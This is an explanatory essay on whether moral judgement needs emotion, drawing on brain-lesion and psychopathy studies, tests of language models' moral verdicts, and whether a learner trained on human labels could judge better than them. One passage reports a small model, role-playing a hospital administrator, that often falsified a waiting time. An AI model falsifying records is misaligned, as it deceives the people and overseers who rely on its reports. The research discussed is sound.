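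Shaun Nichols makes a weaker claim. He thinks moral judgement combines rules with feelings that give some of those rules special force. In one of his experiments, a dinner guest spits into his glass before drinking from it. People tended to think this was wrong even if the host had said it was fine, but they accepted ordinary bad manners if the host allowed them. Disgust seemed to make people treat a rule of etiquette as a moral rule.

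The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgements by quick, emotional intuition and reason afterwards to defend them. In his best-known story, a brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. People who condemned them often mentioned birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both, many ran out of reasons but still condemned the siblings. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. Critics reply that some participants may have doubted that the siblings would be unharmed, or may have thought it wrong to take the risk whatever the outcome.

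Hume's argument about reason is about what moves people to act. Haidt's stories are about what people notice and how much weight they give it. Even if he is right about them, the stories don't show where people's intuitions came from.

### Can reason do the work?

Kant thought sympathy too unreliable to be the basis of morality. He allowed one moral feeling, respect for the moral law, but he thought reason produces it. On his view, a person with no sympathy could still see what duty requires and do it.

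In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared autistic people with people with psychopathy to assess Hume's view that moral concern depends on sympathy. If Hume was right, people who find it hard to read or share the feelings of others should find it hard to be moral. Many autistic people have trouble telling what someone else feels, yet many are conscientious, anxious to be fair and upset to learn that they have hurt somebody. People with psychopathy often read others well enough to manipulate them, but don't seem to treat other people's interests as reasons, and often neglect their own long-term interests too. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs a concern to act on reasons, which is closer to Kant's view than to Hume's.

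The argument works against the idea that moral agency requires a gift for empathy. It is weaker against sentimentalism in general, because someone can fail to notice that a person is upset and still care. An autistic woman might not notice that she has hurt a friend, but be distressed when he explains it to her. A strong concern to do right may also be an emotion itself. Kennett's comparison therefore still allows that feelings move people to act, but it suggests that careful thought can partly make up for weak social intuition.

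### Learning through admiration

Linda Zagzebski thinks we learn about goodness through the emotion of admiration. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), she compares this with the history of the word "gold". People used the word correctly, by pointing at samples, for thousands of years before chemists discovered what gold is. In the same way, she thinks, we can point to admirable people before we have any theory of what makes them good, and then find out what goodness involves by studying them. On her account, a virtue is a trait we admire in such people, and their motives show us what a good motive is like.

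Kant thought that nobody could recognise a good example without already having a standard. Zagzebski answers that admiration picks out the example, and the standard comes later. People also admire charming tyrants, so she says we should trust only admiration that survives reflection, including reflection on what we learn about the person. Someone who admired the spiteful doctor for exposing a fraud would probably stop when he heard about the grudge, and this change of feeling would teach him that motive matters.

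Admiration also makes people want to resemble the person they admire, which helps move them to act. This goes beyond Aristotle's idea that people become just by practising just acts, because it explains why a learner would want to practise.

A language model has read a huge number of descriptions of admirable people, including reasons for admiring them. If it feels no admiration, it can still learn whom people admire, but it relies on them to have admired the right people. It may not need to feel admiration to imitate admirable people. When Anthropic trained models on stories about AI characters who behave well, the models' own conduct improved, whether or not they felt anything about the characters.

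### Patients who excuse a failed poisoning

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, helps produce emotional responses. Adults who suffer damage there usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules, but they often show little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. Their skin also shows weaker signs of arousal when they look at disturbing pictures.

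Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six such patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Participants read 50 scenarios and answered questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" The groups' answers didn't differ detectably on the 18 non-moral scenarios or on 11 moral ones with indirect harm, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one.

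The patients differed from the comparison groups on the 21 scenarios that involved harming someone directly, but only where there was a strong reason to do it. None of the patients was willing to abandon a baby just to avoid caring for it. In harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, but lacked the aversion that stops most people from smothering the baby when those rules conflict.

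Those dilemmas don't separate intention from outcome. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) separated them in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, a study of nine patients, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people. In their stories, for example, someone might put sugar in a friend's coffee thinking it was poison, or poison thinking it was sugar. Participants rated the action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

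The patients judged accidents, successful attempts to do harm and harmless acts much as other people did, but they were far more lenient towards failed attempts to do harm. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. The comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible, though this difference was not reliable.

The patients did consider intention, though the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) comes close to concluding that they ignored it. They thought a failed poisoning worse than an ordinary cup of coffee, and a successful one worse than an accident. In another study, *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (2018), patients with this damage were not significantly worse than other people at detecting intentions. They seem to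 recognise a bad intention but give it too little weight when nobody gets hurt. The researchers think that most people feel something when they imagine one person planning to poison another, and that the patients don't.

This fits the idea that emotion draws attention to what matters and gives it weight, though the study didn't measure anyone's emotions during the task. Other work supports a link between emotion and moral judgement. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to a dilemma are less willing to harm someone for the greater good. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more arousal than usual and rejected such harms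 more often than healthy people did.

"Less emotion" is too simple a description of the prefrontal patients, however. When someone offers them an unfair share of some money, they refuse it more often than other people do, although refusing leaves both sides with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues explain that these patients feel little for others but lose their temper easily when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* also points out that the games involved real money, while nothing depended on the answers to the dilemmas.

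The patients in both studies of moral judgement were adults when the damage occurred, so they had already had decades to learn from emotion. That may be why most of their verdicts were normal. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly and reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. We would expect this if emotion is needed for learning values and less needed for keeping them, but two people are very little evidence.

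### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a better test of whether people learn morality through emotion, because it usually begins early in life. People with this personality disorder have little empathy or guilt and are often impulsive and deceitful. The psychologist James Blair proposed that children normally learn not to hit others because they find a victim's distress unpleasant. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes this distress as a kind of punishment, which a child with psychopathic traits hardly feels. Such a child should therefore have trouble learning why hitting is wrong.

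Blair looked for this using a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel had developed for children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, a child hears about someone who hits a classmate or wears pyjamas to school. The researcher asks whether the act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or in another school or country. By age four, most children say that wearing pyjamas would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

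Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders didn't make this distinction. Surprisingly, as *Psychopaths and blame* points out, they tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. Prisoners who want to seem reformed have a reason to answer this way, and Blair's sample was small.

For *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl later gave 109 offenders a version of the test that made it harder to look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

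In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 sacrificial dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups were less willing to harm someone directly than indirectly, and the groups' answers didn't differ reliably. In a separate test, the psychopathic men showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol under pressure, unlike the others. If the psychopathic men lacked normal emotional responses and still gave normal verdicts, such responses can't be necessary for those verdicts.

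With 14 men in the group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also used the question "Would you do it?", which is about conduct. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both that question and whether the act was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This supports the conclusion of Cima and colleagues that the deficit is in caring, but the support is awkward because they had found no difference in answers to "Would you do it?"

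*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning. Psychopathy therefore accounted for about 2.6% and 1% of the variation in answers, the squares of those correlations. People who treat others very differently give similar answers on these tests.

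The tests may miss something because most of them don't vary intention and outcome separately. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) did so in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, with 20 psychopathic and 25 other prisoners. In one story, Grace puts white powder from a container marked "sugar" in a friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. The table shows the average permissibility ratings for each kind of story, again from 1 to 7.

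| Case | Psychopathic prisoners | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Failed attempt to harm | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| Harmless act | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The only difference was in judgements of accidents, and it was just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The psychopathic men seem to have been less troubled by the friend's death, so they had less reason to hold it against Grace. This fits Cushman's idea that blame comes partly from a process that starts with the harm.

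Brain damage and psychopathy both reduce feeling for others, but in these experiments they led to leniency in opposite cases. The patients with brain damage were too lenient when someone meant harm but caused none, and the psychopathic men were lenient when someone caused a death innocently. It is doubtful whether the psychopathic men were mistaken. Grace read the label and had no reason to suspect poison, so anyone who thinks she did nothing wrong should accept that the psychopathic prisoners judged her better than the others did. Emotion makes people give weight to a victim's suffering, and sometimes they give it too much when judging the person who caused it.

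Psychopathy offers the clearest evidence that emotion moves people to act. It is much weaker evidence that people need the usual feelings to learn moral verdicts, since psychopathic offenders know most of those verdicts. They may still learn them in a different way. A boy who was never troubled by anyone's tears can learn the rules from parents, teachers and police, who do have feelings about those rules. A language model trained on human verdicts would be in a similar position.

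Such a learner's knowledge may have gaps. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and that psychopathy has more effect on judgements about causing distress. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some American online workers what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

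### Real money and apparent shocks

Almost all these experiments asked people to imagine a situation. In FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues' *What we say and what we do* (2012), people could make a little money by letting someone else receive painful electric shocks. Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* reports that most people who only imagined the choice said they would never take the money, but many of those who really faced it did.

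In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested a real version of the trolley problem with mice. Participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five a painful shock, and pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked, but participants didn't know that. A separate group of 83 people only read about the choice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, this group was twice as likely to leave the button alone as the people in the laboratory. People who preferred to reason from outcomes more often said they would press the button, but this preference didn't predict whether participants in the laboratory pressed it.

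Making the choice real had very different effects in the two cases. When money was on offer, people caused more pain than others had said they would. With the mice, where nobody stood to gain, people more often acted to reduce the total pain. Real consequences for a victim are a different kind of stake from a real temptation for the person choosing, and only the temptation gives a reason to behave badly.

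Both results are mainly about what moves people to act, but attention may also be involved. The more FeldmanHall and colleagues told participants about the situation, the closer their hypothetical answers came to real behaviour, so some of the gap must come from how little a short story contains. In a related brain-imaging study, *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), real and hypothetical choices both engaged areas associated with concern for others. Real choices also engaged the amygdala and anterior cingulate, which are important for emotion, while hypothetical ones relied on areas used for imagining. This doesn't prove that emotion changed what people chose.

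### A judge with nothing to lose

If a hospital let a machine decide which complaints against its doctors deserve an investigation, many people would object that the machine has nothing to lose. One reason is accountability. A doctor who accuses an innocent colleague can lose her reputation, and others can demand that she explain herself, so she has a reason to check the evidence again. Another reason is that she can learn from her mistakes. If she does ruin an innocent man, she will have to see him in the corridor and will probably remember him the next time she suspects somebody, whereas the machine would move on to the next complaint unaffected.

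There is some evidence that accountability improves judgement. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, people who had been angered by something unrelated blamed and punished others more. The anger had less effect on people who expected to account for their verdicts.

The point about correction is less convincing, because a learner needs to find out that it was wrong but doesn't have to suffer for it. A weather forecaster improves because she sees every day whether it rained, even if nobody penalises her for a wrong forecast. Training also corrects a machine without making it suffer in the ordinary sense. The hospital's machine doesn't find out how its cases turned out, but the hospital could supply that information.

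People with something to lose can also learn the wrong lesson, because they usually suffer for bad outcomes rather than bad judgement. The dutiful doctor checked the bills as carefully as anyone could, and her decision to report her colleague was sound. But if the colleague sues her, she may decide never to report anyone again. The spiteful doctor gets thanks from the hospital and may conclude that her grudges are a good guide to fraud. A learner that corrected itself only by its gains and losses would come to judge decisions by their outcomes.

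Others see the machine's detachment as an advantage. A judge who owns shares in a company doesn't hear cases about it, because people are bad at being fair when they stand to lose by it. The participants who took money for shocks had probably never expected to do so. A machine that can't gain from the verdict avoids that problem, and it has no colleague to envy or promotion to protect.

But someone with no personal interest in a case can still care about the people in it. Hume thought moral judgement required people to take a steady, general point of view and set aside their own interests. Adam Smith, a fellow sentimentalist, imagined an impartial spectator who does the same. Both expected this observer to sympathise with the people involved. Their view supports taking the envious doctor off the case, but gives no reason to replace her with someone who doesn't care what happens to the accused.

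A machine may also be less detached than it looks. When the small model was told that it was Dana, the hospital administrator, it often falsified the waiting time, though it had no job to lose. It had learned from text written by people with jobs to lose, and it behaved somewhat as they might.

### Disgust and anger in language models

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on taboo but harmless acts like that of the siblings. The models rated the acts only slightly less wrong than people do. Their ratings of wrongness followed their ratings of how bothersome the act was, not how harmful, as people's do. If such verdicts depend on disgust, a system that has never felt any should find nothing wrong with these acts.

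A learner can learn the verdicts that go with a feeling from text alone, without having the feeling. People who write about revolting acts usually also call them wrong, so a model can learn the connection without being revolted. The people who wrote the text may still have needed emotion to reach those verdicts.

A second study in the same paper tested whether GPT-5 acted on its moral judgements. The model consistently condemned the acts, but it frequently helped people who asked for help with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the person stated a malicious purpose. The researchers treat the help it gave despite condemning the acts as a failure to turn judgement into conduct, and it does look like the gap one would expect if nothing moved the model to act on its judgements. The model's behaviour could also be reasonable, since someone can think it wrong to eat a dead pet and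 still consider it the owner's business, and most people would want the model to tell a harmless request from a malicious one.

Other researchers have tried adding something like emotion to a model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used two methods on a small version of Qwen3, an openly available Chinese model. In the first, they told the model how it felt by describing a character or an upsetting event. In the second, they added numbers associated with an emotion to its internal state, much as Wu and Shi did with hostility.

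The model then judged invented criminal and civil cases. When the researchers induced anger, it punished more severely, as angry people do. Inducing disgust made it condemn acts more harshly in general, though it still judged more harmful acts to be worse. Tak and colleagues note that psychologists still dispute how reliable the effect of disgust is in people.

A model told that it was afraid reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do, then overdid it. In tests, it almost never took a gamble, however good the odds. Adding the numbers instead made its written reasoning sound frightened, while its choices changed less and still depended on the odds. These changes look more human, but they were less reliable, and some didn't match people at all. Angry people give less to welfare claimants than people in a neutral mood, but adding anger to the model this way made it give more.

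These results suggest that emotion does not always help people give weight to what matters. The anger had nothing to do with the cases, so it made the punishments harsher without giving extra weight to any particular feature of a case. A person's anger at a poisoner, by contrast, is a response to what he tried to do, and the brain-damaged patients' verdicts suggest what happens without that response. To help a machine judge a case, an emotion would have to respond to the right features, which the machine would already have to recognise.

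None of these experiments shows whether a model feels anything. Its answers would be the same whether the added numbers produced something like anger or only made it more likely to give the verdicts that angry people give.

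## Can a learner judge better than the people who supplied its examples?

The psychopathic prisoners excused Grace, who unknowingly poisoned her friend's coffee. Most people disagreed with them, but the prisoners may have been right. Training on most people's verdicts would penalise a learner for agreeing with the prisoners. To judge better than the people who supplied its examples, the learner would have to reject some of their verdicts and have a reason for choosing which ones.

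### From what people say to what is right

An old objection is that recorded verdicts can't supply such a reason. In the *Treatise*, Hume complains that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly start saying how they ought to be. An "ought" is a new kind of claim, so he thinks the writer must explain how it follows from claims that don't contain one. A moral data set records only what is the case, for example that eight in ten people called a report wrong. A million more labels would make that figure more precise, but it still wouldn't follow that the report was wrong.

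Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that systems like Delphi rest on the unstated assumption that whatever most people call wrong is wrong. At best, such a system reproduces the opinions people held when they labelled its examples, much as an opinion poll would. But an output such as "it's wrong" treats the average opinion as correct. Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, which a model trained on their judgements could learn.

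Talat and colleagues contrast moral questions with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Anyone could check the answer by weighing the ox. They say morality has no single answer that anyone can check, so averaging moral verdicts is a "category error". They also think societies improve their moral views by arguing about them, as happened with slavery, and that an average gives people nobody to argue with, a result they call "populism without democracy".

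The example of the Roma is a good reason not to trust averages. But if a majority can be wrong about the Roma, a learner trained on its verdicts could in principle be less wrong than the majority. Talat and colleagues could reply that people discover such mistakes through debate, not by collecting labels.

Defenders of learning from judgements can also accept Hume's point. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight agrees that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, and concludes that we have little choice but to appeal to some kind of human judgement. The disagreement is then about which judgements to trust and what to do with them.

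### Choosing the judges

John Rawls (1951) proposed an answer in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, which begins by describing a competent judge. Such a judge has ordinary intelligence, knows the facts, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for his own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls doesn't define competent judges by their verdicts, because it would then be circular to use those verdicts as evidence for moral principles, as he wants to do.

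He also uses only their *considered judgements*. The case must be real, and the judge must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, with nothing to gain or fear from the result. The judge must feel certain of the verdict and must not have reached it by deliberately applying a moral theory. Other competent judges must also agree about similar cases. Few of the labels in Delphi's training set would qualify, since crowdworkers judged short descriptions and heard from nobody involved.

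The next step is to find principles that would produce the same verdicts if someone applied them deliberately. A machine learner similarly fits a rule to its labels, but Rawls requires more than a good fit. Competent judges should be able to accept the principle after open discussion, and it should help them with cases they found difficult. It should also sometimes prevail over one of their considered judgements. Rawls observes that people often blame others for traits they couldn't have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, people often keep the rule and withdraw the blame.

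A learner that could do this might end up with better verdicts than it started with. Rawls later called this two-way adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which only tidies up a person's initial judgements, from a wide one. In the wide version, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology, and may give up judgements he was sure of.

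Requiring certainty could prevent this kind of change. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who is somewhat drawn to equality but has little confidence in it. If he discards every judgement he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind. A developer who removes every label that annotators hesitated over takes the same risk. Huckleberry Finn's belief that he was wrong to help Jim would probably have survived such a filter.

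### Two verdicts on a selfish donor

We can try this on the experiments on tainted altruism. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) recruited 501 Americans to repeat the experiment about a businessman who spends millions to attract customers. Participants rated how ethical he was, how much they approved of his behaviour and how much they liked him, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Some participants also read a reminder that he could have spent the money the other way.

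| | Gave to a children's hospital | Paid for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| **No reminder** | 5.28 | 6.76 |
| **Reminder of the alternative** | 6.56 | 5.58 |

A learner trained on these ratings has to decide whether the donor is better or worse than the advertiser. The vote count depends on how many people saw the reminder, so it can't decide the question.

The learner could first try to identify which people were in a better position to judge. The reminder made people compare the businessman's options, as a competent judge should. But it also pushed them towards a verdict, because it stated that advertising would have given charity nothing and a donation would have given it everything.

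So the learner looks for a principle. One possibility is that if two people spend the same money from the same motive, the one who does more good is no worse than the other. This conflicts with the ratings people gave without a reminder. To decide between the principle and those ratings, the learner can look at how people judged Newman and Cain's selfish volunteers, one at a shelter and one at a coffee shop, when they read about both. Seeing the cases side by side removed the verdict that the man at the shelter was worse, but did not lead people to judge him better. This supports the principle, but does not show that the man who does more good is morally better.

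Before rejecting the first verdict, the learner should consider what might justify it. Alcala and colleagues also asked how deceptive the businessman was. Without a reminder, he scored 5.06 if he donated and 3.36 if he advertised. People know why a company advertises, but a donor may be letting them think he is generous. If he is, he differs from the advertiser in honesty as well as in how much good he does, so the principle doesn't cover the case.

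The story doesn't say that the donor pretended to be selfless. The learner could therefore conclude that the donor is no worse than the advertiser, that he deserves no credit for his motive, and that a donor who did pretend might be worse than both. No group's average rating expresses this verdict, but every judgement in it is one that people could recognise as their own.

Someone else could follow the same steps, be more suspicious of the donor, and reach a different conclusion. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised the deeper worry that holding an initial belief strongly is no evidence that the belief is credible. Making such beliefs consistent might then produce only a consistent fiction. Defenders reply that a view that has survived comparison with its rivals is at least more credible than an unexamined one. That seems right, but it shows only that the learner has improved on its starting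 point, not that its conclusions are true.

### The surgeon at three in the morning

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a more practical way to improve on people's judgements. They describe a transplant surgeon who had only a few minutes at 3 a.m. to decide which patient would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a system that can predict what he would have decided had he been informed, clear-headed and impartial.

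Researchers first ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should and should not affect the choice. They clarify the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the list with new participants. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, while the vast majority thought race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants.

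Participants then choose between pairs of patients where some features favor one patient and some favor the other. One patient might have more children to support, for example, while the other has waited longer. Participants can also flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider unimportant. A machine-learning system uses these choices to model how each person weighs the features.

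So far, the model only describes people's judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest three corrections:

- **Ignorance:** Researchers give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change.
- **Confusion:** Researchers vary how many patients and features participants have to compare. Someone who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine patients to consider may be overwhelmed.
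- **Bias:** Researchers hide features such as race. They also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney, because a postcode can indirectly reveal race.

Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, inspired the first correction by arguing in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar confirmed this.

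Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg stress that the corrections apply standards people already accept. People on both sides of a moral dispute accuse their opponents of ignorance, confusion and bias, so they agree that these are faults. This suggests a partial answer to Hume's objection, because the "ought" would come from those shared standards and not from the survey results alone. The method could also help with the dutiful doctor whose report ruined an innocent colleague. If annotators blamed the doctor less after learning how carefully she had checked the bills, the model should use their second verdict.

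The method can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone endorses. If most people thought race should affect who gets a kidney, race would go on the list of relevant features. Confusion is also hard to distinguish from a sensible response to context. For example, having children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has been convicted of abusing them.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't claim that their system would show what is "really and truly moral". They would leave the decision to the surgeon, who could think again if the system's answer differed from his. The model also uses features that people named, so a patient who didn't get the kidney could find out which ones counted against her and challenge them. This partly answers Talat and colleagues' worry about debate, though a surgeon with only a few minutes might accept the system's answer without thinking again.

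### When many labels beat one

A learner can also judge better than its teachers without correcting anyone's reasoning, provided that their errors are random. Suppose the right verdict depends only on motive, and annotators apply this rule to 1,000 cases but make random slips in 50. A learner that works out the rule can judge all 1,000 cases correctly, but it will score only 95% when tested against the annotators' labels, because 50 of them are wrong. A learner that has memorised the labels will score 100% while repeating all 50 errors.

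Collecting several labels for each case can help too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. The theorem concerns a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

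Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of being right. With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three is right about 65% of the time and the majority of 101 about 98%. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority of three is right about 35% of the time and the majority of 101 only about 2%. This could happen in cases where motive and outcome conflict, if motive should decide the verdict but annotators follow outcome 60% of the time.

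Shared evidence also limits how accurate a group can be. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. The hair would mislead even an ideal juror, so adding jurors won't help. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

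Suppose that 10% of written cases are misleading, and that annotators have a 60% chance of reading each case as an ideal judge would. The majority of 101 annotators reads the case that way about 98% of the time. It is right when it does so and the case isn't misleading, or when it misreads a misleading case:

(0.9 × 0.98) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.884

Adding more annotators could never raise this above 90%. A record that leaves out the spiteful doctor's motive is misleading in this way. People tend to presume good intentions, so a thousand readers might all think she acted from a sense of duty.

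Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumptions of independence and competence are in basic tension. To treat people's errors as independent, we have to consider separately the cases that mislead everybody. But in those cases, each person is no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

Combining verdicts by majority can create contradictions that none of the annotators would accept. Suppose three annotators agree that a doctor earns credit for her report if, and only if, she checked the evidence and acted from duty. The first thinks she did both. The second thinks she checked the evidence but acted from spite, and the third thinks she acted from duty but did not check the evidence. Most of them think she checked the evidence and most think she acted from duty, but most also deny her credit. A learner that copied the majority on every question would contradict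 the rule that all three accept.

In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describe Delphi's answers as a statistical mixture of opinions about similarly worded situations. An early version of Delphi labelled violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral, though few of its annotators would have agreed. Allen and Karlan think a machine can't learn ethics from cases alone or from principles alone.

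### What "better" would mean

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer. Whether moral questions have one is a matter for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about.

A *realist* thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. On this view, a learner judges better if its verdicts are more often true, and it could outdo all its teachers, as an astronomer can correct what everyone believes about the stars. But this is difficult to check, because nobody can compare moral verdicts with the moral facts except by making more moral judgements. Rawls thought the rules for weighing scientific evidence were in a similar position, because people test them against careful judgements about what to believe. This makes the difficulty less peculiar to ethics but doesn't remove it.

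A *constructivist* thinks the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure would produce, such as a choice of principles by people in fair conditions. On this view, a better learner comes closer to that answer. If the procedure is for informed and impartial people to judge the case, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's system would be predicting the right answer itself, though they claim only that such people's verdicts are evidence of what is right. But a constructivist who thinks people must actually debate and agree could say, with Talat and colleagues, that no prediction can replace their agreement.

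A *relativist* thinks that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. On this view, a learner could still apply a society's standards better than most of its members do, for instance by noticing that people excuse their friends for things they condemn in strangers. It couldn't improve on the standards themselves, except by making them more consistent. Many people find this hard to accept, because it seems to imply that someone who opposed slavery in a society whose standards fully supported it was mistaken.

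### A bruised eye in Los Angeles and Fiji

People from different cultures give different weight to intention, and probably to motive too. Suppose 1,000 people in Los Angeles mostly excuse the guest who trips at a crowded party and bruises a stranger's eye, while 1,000 people in Yasawa, Fiji, mostly blame him. A learner that averaged their verdicts would conclude that he is somewhat to blame. A realist has no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between the two groups, and a relativist would say that the average misrepresents both societies. People who grew up with the same customs may also share the same errors, so the 2,000 labels could carry little more information than two.

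A better first step is to check whether the groups disagree about morality or only about how careless the guest was. Researchers could apply the kidney method's correction for ignorance by telling both groups exactly how careful he was. If their verdicts then matched, both groups would be judging by carelessness, and the learner could adopt that rule.

Judgements about motive need a similar check. Even if spite would matter morally, someone from a society where people doubt that anyone can know another person's thoughts has a reason to ignore a doctor's alleged spite, because he doesn't trust the allegation. Researchers could ask him what he would say if he knew that she had acted from spite.

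If the groups still disagreed, they might have reached different reflective equilibria. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises people in this case to go back over the steps that led them to different views and ask whether they would still take each one. One group might then change its mind. If both remain satisfied, Scanlon thinks their views may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism.

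A realist could accept that both views are justified and still think at least one is false, unless the right standard of care depends on how people live. For example, people may owe each other more caution in a small community where everyone relies on everyone else's labour, because an injury may do more harm there. A constructivist would ask whether the two groups could agree on a rule under fair conditions. A relativist would have the learner keep both verdicts and record where each applies, but that wouldn't settle how to judge a case where the guest came from Los Angeles and the stranger from Yasawa.
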